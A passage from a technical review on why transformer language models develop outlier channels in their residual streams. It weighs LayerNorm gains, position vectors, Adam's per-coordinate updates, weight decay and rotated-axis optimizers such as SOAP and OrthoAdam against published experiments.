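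On this account, the outlier starts in the position vectors. Normalization would shrink it, but the gain and bias restore it, and residual connections carry it to later layers. The account is weak on how the outlier spreads between tokens. In BERT, only the first position's vector has the outlier, yet after the first LayerNorm every token has it. The paper attributes this to the gain that all tokens share, but a gain only multiplies existing values. A gain of 3 turns 0.5 and −0.5 into 1.5 and −1.5, whereas BERT's channel 557 is the lowest entry in nearly every vector. The model needs the bias to produce that from ordinary values of mixed sign. Kovaleva and colleagues likewise found that gain and bias both contribute to BERT's outliers, in proportions that vary by layer.

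The paper tested the positional account by training two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on Wikipedia, one of them without position vectors. In the normal model, the largest entry was in channel 81 for 82.6% of token vectors. The model without position vectors had no such channel, but it had also learned very little. Its perplexity was 354, against 4.3 for the normal model, because without positions it couldn't tell one word order from another. Outliers may not form in a model that trains this badly.

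Position vectors can't explain outlier dimensions in general. He et al. trained 1.2-billion-parameter models that encode position by rotating queries and keys inside the attention layers, so no position vector is added to the residual stream. The kurtosis of channel RMS in one layer of their pre-norm model still peaked above 1,000, where the maximum possible is 2,048.

### Gains as amplifiers

Wei and colleagues, who wanted to run BERT in low precision, described the gain as amplifying outliers. Their remedy, gain migration, moves the gain into the next layer's weights and, on the shortcut, into an explicit multiplication. The LayerNorm then outputs $n' = n + b/g$ (dividing channel by channel) instead of $y = g\odot n + b$, so the low-precision rounding happens before the gain enlarges the values.

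Suppose channel 308 has a normalized value of 8 and a gain of 3, the other channels have values around 1 and gains of 1, and the biases are zero. The output $y$ then reaches 24, while $n'$ reaches only 8, so with the same number of bits, the rounding steps for $n'$ are a third as large.

In this example, the channel was already eight times larger than its neighbours before the gain amplified it. Wei and colleagues' finding therefore concerns the size of BERT's outliers but does not explain their origin. Gain migration cannot test the cause either, because it is designed to leave the finished model's function unchanged.

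Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, made a stronger claim about the LLaMA family and GPT-2, which are pre-norm. They called a channel an outlier if its mean exceeded the average of all values by more than four standard deviations and its own standard deviation was below 1/3. In every model they examined, such channels first appeared at the normalization before the first attention layer. They then removed massive activations, which could have obscured the effect, and tested the two steps of that normalization separately. Multiplying by the gains created new outlier channels, but dividing by the vector's size did not. Replacing the gains of the outlier channels with the average gain eliminated many of the outlier channels in the output.

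LLaMA-3.2-3B performs worse without its outlier gains. Raman and colleagues replaced every gain more than four standard deviations from the mean with the mean, which raised perplexity from 7.83 to 11.42. Changing the same number of random gains raised it only to 7.91. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, perplexity reached 61.95, compared with 8.04 for random gains.

However, Raman and colleagues counted outliers in the normalized copy that each layer reads, and in a pre-norm model that copy never returns to the stream. If every channel in the stream has a typical size of 1 and channel 7 has a gain of 10, channel 7 is an outlier in the copy but not in the stream. Multiplying the gains into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ would remove the outlier from the copy without changing the model's predictions. Outlier channels therefore first appear after the gains almost as a matter of arithmetic, because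 multiplying channels by unequal numbers makes them more unequal.

The measurement is useful for quantization because the hardware multiplies the copy, but it can't explain large values in the stream itself. The first normalization also acts before any layer has written to the stream, so the outliers that build up later have not yet formed. Pre-norm models don't always have large gains either, since the gains on the outlier channels of Alibaba's Qwen models are very small.

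### Which came first

In BERT, extreme gains and outlier channels coincide, and the post-norm architecture explains how a large gain enlarges a channel. This is compatible with gains causing the outliers, but also with a channel becoming large for some other reason and its gain becoming extreme afterward.

The gradients make the reverse order plausible. For token $t$ and channel $j$, the normalization outputs $y_{t,j}=g_j n_{t,j}+b_j$. With $L$ for the loss,

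$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_j}=\sum_t n_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{t,j}},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}=\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{t,j}}.$$

The gain's gradient is proportional to the values already in the channel. If channel 308 is ten times larger than channel 309 and the loss is equally sensitive to both outputs, the gain on channel 308 gets a gradient ten times as large. If the channel also holds roughly the same value $c$ for every token, as outlier dimensions often do, the gain's gradient is about $c$ times the bias's gradient, so the two parameters change together. Kovaleva and colleagues' rule selects channels where the gain and the bias are both extreme, as one would expect in a channel that was already an outlier. The correlation therefore doesn't establish whether BERT's outliers or its extreme gains came first.

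Timing doesn't settle the question either. In Kovaleva and colleagues' BERT-medium run, the gains and biases began to drift and the loss began to fall around step 50,000, but Puccetti and colleagues point out that the learning-rate warm-up ended at about the same time. All of a model's weights change quickly when the learning rate peaks, so simultaneous changes in gains and loss are weak evidence that one caused the other. Puccetti and colleagues also examined public checkpoints of a BERT-base model with outliers in channels 218 and 674, and found that deleting channel 218 clearly hurt MNLI accuracy only after 80,000 steps. This shows when the model came to depend on the channel, but not whether the gain or the residual stream changed first.

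Learned gains are not sufficient to cause outliers. The RoBERTa model without position vectors kept its LayerNorms and formed no outliers, although it trained poorly, which makes it weak evidence. Puccetti and colleagues found two outlier channels in a vision transformer, but none in ESM, a transformer for protein sequences, or Wav2Vec, one for speech, though both also have learned gains. They suggest that these two models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 symbols may be the reason.

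### Training without gains

A direct test of whether gains cause outliers is to train a model without them. Elhage and colleagues did this with their 200-million-parameter model by replacing LayerNorm with single-scale RMSNorm, which treats every channel the same. The new model performed as well as the old one. If gains caused outliers, its per-token kurtosis should have fallen to about 3, but it was broadly similar to the LayerNorm model's and, if anything, higher.

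He and colleagues similarly compared LayerNorm, ordinary RMSNorm, and a version with no learned parameters, which only divides each vector by its RMS. Their models were smaller, with about 130 million parameters, 6 layers and 768 channels, and were trained on computer code. All three pre-norm models developed strong outliers, and the one without learned normalization parameters had the highest kurtosis.

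| Normalization | Subtracts the mean | Learned scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | yes | one per channel | strong outliers in both studies |
| RMSNorm | no | one per channel | strong outliers (He and colleagues) |
| Single-scale RMSNorm | no | one for all channels | tails as heavy as with LayerNorm, or heavier (Elhage and colleagues) |
| RMSNorm without parameters | no | none | highest kurtosis (He and colleagues) |

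He and colleagues report that kurtosis peaked more than four orders of magnitude above its starting value. Their measure ranges from 1 to 768 in a model of this width, so the increase must be in the amount by which kurtosis exceeds 1. The effect is very large, and it is strongest in a model with no gains.

The two studies used different data, model sizes and definitions of kurtosis, which makes their agreement more convincing. For GPT-style models they rule out learned gains as a necessary cause. They even hint that gains hold outliers down a little, since kurtosis was at least as high without them in both studies, though a difference of that kind could easily come from a particular training run. (Kaul and colleagues have since varied the normalization and the optimizer together.)

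### Why BERT remains an open case

Both removal tests used autoregressive language models, which predict the next token from the earlier ones. BERT instead fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and its gains act on the stream directly. He and colleagues partly addressed the second difference by training post-norm models on next-token prediction, and these models also developed outliers. But they didn't train a BERT-style model to fill in hidden words.

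None of the BERT studies described above retrained the model without gains, and He and colleagues mention no such experiment in their review of earlier work on outliers. The closest experiment trained RoBERTa without position vectors, which removed a different candidate cause and left the gains in place. A simple test would be to train BERT twice on the same data, once normally and once with its gains and biases fixed at 1 and 0, and compare the two token streams.

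Outliers could still form in a model without LayerNorm gains and biases. Every vector would leave a LayerNorm with mean 0 and variance 1, so one of 768 channels could reach at most $\sqrt{767}\approx 27.7$, with all the others at about −0.04. The layers could approximate this pattern by writing large values to one channel. The results for GPT-style models make it likely that some outliers would appear, but they would probably be smaller than in the standard BERT, where a gain multiplies them at every normalization. For BERT, the evidence therefore supports the view that gains amplify outliers, but it can't yet rule out that gains also cause them.

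### Normalization without gains

Normalization plays some part in outliers. The Outlier Protected block, designed by He and colleagues, removes the normalization before each attention and feed-forward layer and multiplies each layer's output by a small number before adding it to the residual stream. It also normalizes the queries and keys inside the attention layers, which stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens and keeps training stable.

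At 1.2 billion parameters, the new model matched the standard pre-norm model's perplexity of 13.9 on a collection of books. Its kurtosis peaked at about 20, while the standard model's peaked above 1,000 in one layer. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers was below 10 for the new model and above 600 for the standard one.

The new block changes several things at once, so this comparison can't show that normalization accounts for the whole reduction. In a model that kept its LayerNorms, shrinking the layer outputs was enough to cut peak kurtosis about tenfold. He and colleagues isolated the effect better in a smaller experiment, where they took a model built from the new blocks and put back a single LayerNorm just before the unembedding. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks, nearest the added LayerNorm, and hardly changed in the earlier ones.

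Normalization therefore encourages outliers even without learned gains. The parameter-free version only divides the vector by its size. This could make a large component useful to the model, but it can't favour channel 308 over a direction spread across all 768 channels. Nothing in the forward computation of Elhage and colleagues' single-scale model singles out the axes either, so they suspected Adam's per-weight step sizes.

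## How Adam's per-coordinate updates single out the axes

Outliers form in GPT-style models that have no learned gains, so the main suspected cause is now Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all weights.

### Why a rotation changes Adam but not SGD

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on a small batch of text and moves the weights $w$ in proportion to it:

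$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam, which takes its name from *Adam* (2014), keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2,\qquad w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

The squaring and the division act on each weight separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The constant $\epsilon$, typically $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

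Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that SGD doesn't depend on the axes. Rotate the weights by a matrix $R$ and redefine the loss so that its value at $Rw$ equals the old value at $w$. The gradient then changes from $g$ to $Rg$, and SGD computes

$$Rw-\eta Rg=R\,(w-\eta g).$$

After the update, one run's weights are still a rotation of the other's, so the two runs remain rotated copies of each other throughout training. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of gradients, preserves this relationship because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average.

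The same argument fails for Adam at the squaring step. Take two weights with gradient $(1,\,0.01)$.

1. At the first step, the corrected averages equal $g$ and $g^2$, so Adam divides each entry by its own absolute value. The step is proportional to $(1,1)$.
2. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The gradient becomes $(0.700,\,0.714)$, and Adam's step is again proportional to $(1,1)$.
3. Rotating that step back into the original axes gives $(1.41,\,0)$.

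SGD's step is proportional to $(1,\,0.01)$ whether it works in the original or the rotated axes. When Adam works in the original axes, it moves the second weight as far as the first, although the second weight's gradient is a hundred times smaller. When it works in the rotated axes, it doesn't move the second weight at all.

The same thing happens in the residual stream. Rotating the stream by $Q$ changes the gradient of a weight matrix that writes to it from $G$ to $QG$. This mixes the gradient's rows, and Adam then rescales each mixed entry by its own size. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that reordering the axes or flipping their signs only reorders or flips Adam's updates in the same way. Adam therefore favours the axes as a set, but doesn't favour channel 308 over channel 309. This fits the finding that different random seeds put the outliers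 in different channels.

Singh tested the effect on pairs of small transformers learning addition modulo 47. The models in each pair started with differently rotated queries and keys, but they computed the same function because the rotations left every attention score unchanged. They stayed together to within rounding error under SGD and under a variant of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights. Under ordinary Adam they diverged at the first step, and their outputs differed about 10,000 times more than those of a pair that started with only a tiny perturbation between them. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Singh's rotations act inside attention heads rather than on the residual stream, but the mathematics is the same.

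Adam benefits from the network's ordinary axes. While training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Maes and colleagues rotated the gradient at random, let Adam take its step in the rotated axes, and rotated the step back. Training was 16% slower when the rotation mixed all the model's weights. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same output unit did no harm. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, these rotations mix weights on different stream channels, so the benefit probably doesn't come from the stream's own axes.

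### Rotating the stream during training

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam singles out the axes, but they didn't train a model with a different optimizer. They had found that rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, but rounding errors could still have mattered during training. To check this, they trained two more 200-million-parameter models with fixed random rotations built in. One rotation was applied to the activations each time a layer wrote to the residual stream, and another each time a layer read from it.

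In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation $R$ to its output before adding it to the stream, and applied $R^\top$ to what it read from the stream to undo the rotation. The layers therefore computed what they would in a normal model, but the additions took place in rotated axes, so the stream's axes no longer coincided with those of the layers' weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues measured a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream's axes. In the layers' axes, just before each feed-forward layer, the tails were about as heavy as in the normal model.

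This result is the main evidence against floating-point precision as the cause. The additions that lose digits happen in the residual stream, so if precision were the cause, the outliers should have appeared along the stream's axes, but they appeared along the axes of the weights.

In the independent-rotations model, each read and each write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared axes. The stream's kurtosis was again about 3, and there were only small tails along the layers' own axes, mostly in early layers. So a single layer can produce a slight alignment with its axes, but large outliers need many layers that share the same axes.

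Both models reached essentially the same loss as the normal one, which suggests that aligned outliers are a side effect of training rather than something a model needs. The result is also weaker evidence against the floating-point precision explanation, since a model that needed separate coordinates for precision should have performed worse without them.

The remaining cause had to act on the weights as the computer stores them. Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same factor, and gradient clipping usually rescales the whole gradient by one number, so neither depends on the axes, but Adam's per-coordinate updates do. This argument by elimination depends on the list of possible causes being complete. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they could not conclusively attribute the effect to Adam, because another mechanism might be responsible. They did not train a model with a different optimizer.

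### Replacing Adam with SGD

In 2024, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. The researchers said they had shown "conclusively" that Adam causes outlier channels.

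Later work has tended to treat the question as settled. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantize, lists this comparison as evidence that extreme magnitudes are mostly artifacts of optimization. The result is striking, but "conclusively" is too strong.

SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, which complicates the comparison. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the extra steps gave the SGD model more time to develop outliers. He and colleagues also trained a 15-million-parameter network without attention to classify small images, a task on which SGD and Adam learn at similar speeds. Adam's kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers. SGD's was always lower, and in the network with pre-norm layers it fell during training. However, their language models reach far higher kurtosis than any of their image classifiers, so this experiment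 is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Scale is a more serious limitation. The model tested had 12 million parameters and was trained on children's stories, so the result may not hold for models with billions of parameters trained on web text. The test is hard to repeat at that size because SGD trains transformers so slowly.

Replacing Adam with SGD removes per-coordinate scaling, but it also stops the optimizer from rescaling its steps as gradients grow or shrink over training. An optimizer that keeps this rescaling but treats all axes alike would be a better control. Singh's variant of Adam does this by using one shared scale for all weights, although it needed about eight times as many steps as Adam on a matrix-recovery task.

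The SGD model's excess kurtosis of 0 shows that it had no outlier channels, but it could still have had an outlier direction spread across all channels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Adam aligns large components with channels, but weaker evidence that Adam makes those components large.

### Adjusting Adam by degrees

He and colleagues instead changed Adam's settings a little at a time in pre-norm language models. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 in their 130-million-parameter models reduced the kurtosis without slowing training. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0006 did the same in a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

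Raising $\epsilon$ makes Adam behave more like SGD. Suppose the gradients of two weights are typically about $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, Adam divides each gradient by nearly its own size, and both weights move about equally far. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the rescaled gradients are about 0.91 and 0.01, so the weight with the small gradient hardly moves. If outliers depend on Adam's rescaling, a larger $\epsilon$ should reduce them.

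In the 130-million-parameter models, kurtosis, averaged over three seeds, fell steadily as He and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. Changing $\epsilon$ below $10^{-6}$ made little difference. At 7 billion parameters, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but also made training much slower.

The cleanest comparison is with SOAP, an optimizer that keeps Adam's per-coordinate rescaling but applies it along different axes. It builds these axes from statistics used by a related optimizer, Shampoo, which tracks how the gradients of each weight matrix's rows and columns vary together. SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors of these statistics, applies AdamW there, and rotates the step back. Because the axes come from the gradients, they would turn with the residual stream if we rotated it, so SOAP should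 not favour the stream's channels.

He and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models with AdamW and with AdaFactor, a cheaper relative of Adam, and then with each of them in Shampoo's axes. The rotated versions had much lower kurtosis. They also learned faster per step, so slower learning can't explain the difference. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison on a billion tokens with different batch sizes, and hence different numbers of steps, the outcome still depended on whether the optimizer worked in the ordinary axes or the rotated ones. This addresses the worry about step counts far better than the SGD experiment does. (OrthoAdam and Muon, which other researchers combined with changes to normalization, avoid the ordinary axes in other ways.)

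He and colleagues also made cumulative changes to 125-million-parameter models trained on books and Wikipedia. The table gives the kurtosis of channel RMS after training, averaged over layers, for a standard pre-norm model and one with learned gates in its attention layers.

| Setting, each change added to the previous ones | Standard pre-norm | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| Default AdamW | 25.6 | 4.5 |
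| No dropout | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| Peak learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 |
| $\epsilon$ raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 16.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW, with $\epsilon$ back at $10^{-8}$ | 5.1 | 16.7 |

In the standard model, the larger $\epsilon$ helped only modestly, while SOAP removed most of the outliers. In the gated model, SOAP did no better than the larger $\epsilon$, and outliers remained. Changing the axes can therefore remove most outliers, but it doesn't always do so. Dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, also had a large effect, though it has no obvious connection to the axes.

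Other training conditions matter even if the optimizer stays the same. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) used AdamW throughout and varied weight decay, dropout, gradient clipping and the number format used in training. When the weights and activations of a 6-billion-parameter model were converted to 8 bits, its accuracy fell by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001 and by 0.09% with 0.1. Gradient clipping also reduced the loss of accuracy, and more dropout increased it. He and colleagues' kurtosis figures suggest the opposite effect for dropout, although the two groups measured different things.

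The number format had one of the clearest effects. Ahmadian and colleagues compared two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16. bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes, so it is less likely to round very small values to zero. The model trained in fp16 lost more accuracy, and in one of its middle layers the rounding error in the attention inputs was 6.9 times as large. Rounding is therefore relevant to large activations, although Elhage and colleagues' rotations show that it doesn't explain why outliers line up with channels.

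These results are only indirect evidence about outlier dimensions. No channel in any of Ahmadian and colleagues' variants met the usual criterion of values above 6, and looser criteria didn't clearly track the accuracy loss.

### What happens to the large component in rotated axes

One further result from He and colleagues bears on whether Adam makes large components or only lines them up with channels. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the token vectors, rescaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $C=\frac1n\sum_t x_t x_t^\top$. This is a $d\times d$ matrix whose diagonal entry $C_{jj}$ is the mean square of channel $j$, and whose other entries measure how pairs of channels vary together. He and colleagues' equation, divided by $n^2$, is

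$$d\cdot\mathrm{Kurt}_{\mathrm{RMS}}+\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{a,b}(x_a\cdot x_b)^2.$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens are to each other. Rotating the stream preserves every dot product, so it doesn't change the right side and can only move part of the total from one term on the left to the other.

Suppose all tokens have the same vector, so the stream has one dominant direction. The right side is then $d^2$, the largest possible value. If that vector has $\sqrt d$ in one channel and zero elsewhere, that channel is an outlier, the kurtosis is $d$, and the second term on the left is zero. If every entry is 1 instead, there is no outlier channel, the kurtosis is only 1, and the second term makes up nearly all of the total.

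In He and colleagues' 130-million-parameter models, optimizers that worked in rotated axes produced higher similarity between tokens than AdamW and AdaFactor, but lower kurtosis. Almost all of the total came from the second term. This suggests that the models trained in rotated axes still had large components shared by many tokens, but spread over many channels. If so, Adam's main role is to concentrate such components in a few channels. That would still matter, because large values in single channels harm quantization, but something other than Adam would have to explain why the large components exist.

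### How a channel grows

He and colleagues also worked out which part of each training step raises the kurtosis. Kurtosis depends on the average fourth power of the activations. If a training step changes an activation from $x$ to $x+\Delta$, then

$$(x+\Delta)^4-x^4=4x^3\Delta+6x^2\Delta^2+4x\Delta^3+\Delta^4.$$

The full formula sums over tokens and channels but has the same structure. The change $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the terms on the right are of first, second, third and fourth order in the learning rate.

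The first-order term is positive when the step moves $x$ away from zero and negative when it moves $x$ towards zero. The second-order term is always positive, and it is larger for activations that are already large. At $x=10$, steps of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ have first-order terms of $+400$ and $-400$, which cancel, but the second-order term adds 6 for each step. Random back-and-forth steps therefore raise the average fourth power, and do so fastest in the channels with the largest activations.

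When He and colleagues trained without momentum, the accumulated second-order term accounted for most of the growth of the fourth power in the standard pre-norm model. Lowering the learning rate, raising $\epsilon$ and switching to SOAP each shrank this term, which gives a single explanation for why all three reduce outliers.

The account doesn't fully apply to ordinary training, because the first-order term dominated with the usual momentum of 0.9. This is probably because momentum makes successive steps similar, so a step tends to push an activation further in the direction it just moved, and the first-order terms no longer cancel. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) similarly describes momentum as a filter that lets small but persistent gradients accumulate. The expansion also holds for any optimizer, so although it shows which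 terms grow, it doesn't explain why Adam's steps make them grow in a few channels.

McClendon and colleagues looked at growth from the side of the weights, for the massive activations at the sink token. Let $w$ be the weights that write to one channel. They define the maintaining force as

$$G=-\frac{\langle w,\,g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient of those weights. $G$ measures how fast the loss pushes the weights to grow, as a fraction of their current size. Weight decay pulls them back at a rate $\lambda$, so the channel's weights grow if $G>\lambda$ and shrink if $G<\lambda$.

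In the Pythia models, where $\lambda=0.01$, the raw force on the large channels was only about $10^{-4}$, too small for plain gradients to have kept them large. But AdamW rescales the gradient. When McClendon and colleagues computed the force with the rescaled gradient, it was above 0.01 for the large channels as a group and near zero for randomly chosen channels.

Suppose a weight of size 1 has a gradient of $-0.0001$ at every step and a decay of 0.01. Without rescaling, the gradient's push would be far weaker than the decay. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, also 0.0001, so the push becomes 1, a hundred times the decay. If the gradient instead averages $-0.0001$ but fluctuates by about 0.01 from step to step, its typical size is about 0.01, so the push is also about 0.01, which roughly balances the decay and keeps the weight at the same size. Adam's push therefore depends on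 how consistent a gradient is and hardly at all on how large it is. A channel that holds nearly the same value on every text could plausibly get small but very consistent gradients.

Weight decay sets how large the channels become. McClendon and colleagues continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near its peak, with and without decay. The median activation at the sink token kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% on the normal declining schedule. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off rather than falling.

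They then varied the weight decay. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier, and the peak's size scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it. With no decay, the activation did not peak during the run. This may help explain why Ahmadian and colleagues' models with strong weight decay were easier to quantize, although their measurements don't isolate massive activations.

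The exponent of $-1/2$ is only weak evidence about the mechanism. In McClendon and colleagues' model, a channel stops growing when Adam's push balances the decay. They assume that the push varies as some power $q$ of the channel's size, which gives a peak proportional to $\lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$. They chose $q=-1$ because it fits the measured exponent, so the model doesn't predict it independently.

AdamW also produces this power for weights in general. Suppose a step $-\eta u$ has no consistent direction relative to $w$. On average it adds $\eta^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ to the squared length of $w$, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The two balance when

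$$\lVert w\rVert=\lVert u\rVert\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}.$$

Adam's rescaling keeps $\lVert u\rVert$ within a limited range, so the weights settle at a size proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the same square-root target for the overall weight scale in a Pythia-70M training run. The massive activations may therefore follow the usual rule for AdamW weights, with no separate process behind them.

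The balance also doesn't explain why the activations later decline. At a decay of 0.1, the writing weights kept growing, from a length of 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation fell from about 45 to 37. McClendon and colleagues could not establish the cause.

### Gaps in the mechanism

Breaking the symmetry between axes doesn't by itself produce outliers, and Adam's first step works against them. For one token and one feed-forward layer with non-negative activations $h$, the gradient on the weight from unit $k$ to channel $j$ is $\delta_j h_k$, where $\delta_j$ is the loss gradient at that channel. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry, so it moves every channel of the layer's output up or down by the same amount, $\eta\sum_k h_k$. A vector whose entries all have the same size has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

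*Sliding Networks* (2026) contains an exact version of this in a toy network whose output is the average of the products $a_i w_i$, with all $a_i$ and $w_i$ starting as draws from a standard normal distribution. In the limit of a very wide network with negligible $\epsilon$, one Adam step moves each $w_i$ by $+\eta$ or $-\eta$. The result is an even mixture of two bell curves centred at $\eta$ and $-\eta$, and its kurtosis is

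$$3-\frac{2\eta^4}{(1+\eta^2)^2}.$$

For $\eta=1$ this is 2.5. The coordinates are no longer Gaussian, so the axes already matter after one step, but the tails are lighter than a Gaussian's. Some process over many further steps must turn these equal changes into very unequal channels. The second-order growth term could contribute, because it makes channels that are already large grow faster, but nobody has derived the full process for a realistic transformer.

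It is also unclear how layers come to enlarge the same channels. Elhage and colleagues' experiment with independent rotations shows that large outliers need layers with common axes. This suggests that once one layer enlarges a channel, the next layer is more likely to use it, but the experiment doesn't show how this happens.

Adam's push does not determine which channels survive. McClendon and colleagues compared massive activations that stayed large to the end of training with those that collapsed, and the rescaled forces on the two groups overlapped. One survivor had a negative force on text the model had not trained on. These measurements concern the sink token, so they may not apply to outlier dimensions.

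de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, propose a route through the feed-forward layers. The axes inside these layers, unlike the stream's, are privileged by design. If a stream channel gets most of its input from a few feed-forward units, it could inherit their pattern of responses, and Adam's separate step sizes for the output weights might encourage this. They have not tested the idea.

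Their measurements show that alignment with the axes develops slowly. They matched individual channels between Pythia models trained from different seeds and measured how much better the matches were than after a random rotation. The advantage in correlation was about 0.003 at the start of training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000, but the outlier channels in Pythia-12b's last layer had appeared by step 4,000. The proposed route would therefore have to explain why ordinary features line up with the axes so much later than the outliers do.

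## Experiments that vary the optimizer and the normalization together

Outliers survive the removal of learned gains, while moving Adam off its usual axes removes most of them in several experiments. The gains could still be a cause, because nearly all of these experiments changed either the gains or the optimizer and kept the other. If each can produce outliers by itself, outliers will remain when only one is removed. Two groups have trained models that change both, and their results mostly fit this pattern.

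### OrthoAdam and softmax-1

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of web text, varying the attention function, the normalization and the optimizer. Their attention function, softmax-1, is the one that lets a query's weights sum to less than 1:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}},$$

where $x_i$ is the attention score of token $i$. Suppose a query gives three tokens a score of −3 each. Ordinary softmax still hands each of them a third of the attention. Softmax-1 gives each about 4%, so the layer adds almost nothing to the stream. The extra 1 equals $e^0$, so softmax-1 works like ordinary softmax with an additional token that scores 0 for every query and contributes nothing to the average.

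OrthoAdam runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system. Before training, it draws a random rotation $Q$ for each parameter (a whole weight matrix or vector) and keeps it fixed. Each training step then has four parts.

1. Compute the gradient $g$ as usual and rotate it to get $\bar g=Qg$.
2. Update Adam's two running averages with $\bar g$ and $\bar g^2$ instead of $g$ and $g^2$.
3. Divide the averages as Adam does, which gives a step $\bar s$ in the rotated axes.
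4. Rotate the step back, $s=Q^\top\bar s$, and subtract $\eta s$ from the weights.

OrthoAdam rescales one coordinate at a time, so it still favours certain axes, but those axes are random directions that differ for each parameter. Matrices that write to the residual stream in layers 3 and 4, for example, have no favoured directions in common. Elhage and colleagues' model with independent rotations was similar in this respect, and it developed only small tails.

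The next table compares optimizers in models that all use softmax-1 and single-scale RMSNorm. Kurtosis here is the per-token kind, averaged over layers.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest absolute value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 18 | 25.3 |
| Plain SGD, 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 13 | 33.4 |
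| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 44 | 26.8 |

These results are stronger evidence than the TinyStories comparison of SGD and Adam, because the model is about ten times larger and was trained on web text. SGD with momentum also reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so poor training can't explain its low kurtosis, though plain SGD did train poorly. Step count can't explain the OrthoAdam result either, since OrthoAdam ran for as many steps as Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity. Momentum has a smaller effect. It doubled the kurtosis when added to RMSProp and raised it from 3.2 to 5.0 when added to SGD.

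Kaul and colleagues also tested position vectors, which the earlier BERT studies had suspected of causing outlier dimensions. With Adam, LayerNorm and ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 264 with learned position vectors and 283 with no position information. Removing position information raised perplexity only from 26.9 to 27.4, so the model, unlike the RoBERTa trained without position vectors, had still learned its task.

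### Gains bring the outliers back

Kaul and colleagues name adaptive optimizers as the primary contributor to outliers, and say that they fix the problem without changing the architecture. Their own ablation complicates this. The OrthoAdam model with a kurtosis of 3.0 also had single-scale RMSNorm, and the result depends on it. With softmax-1 in every model, the figures are:

| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
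|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm (a gain per channel) | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| RMSNorm with a gain per channel | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| Single-scale RMSNorm | 140.0 | 3.0 |

The model with Adam and per-channel RMSNorm has a kurtosis of 230. Switching to a single scale lowers it by 90, or about 40%, while switching to OrthoAdam instead raises it by about 150. Making both changes lowers it to 3, whereas adding the two separate effects would give about 290.

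Outliers appear when either Adam's usual axes or per-channel gains are present, and disappear only when both are removed. Adding up a separate contribution from each does not fit these numbers. Elhage and colleagues and He and colleagues kept Adam, which explains why they found strong outliers without gains.

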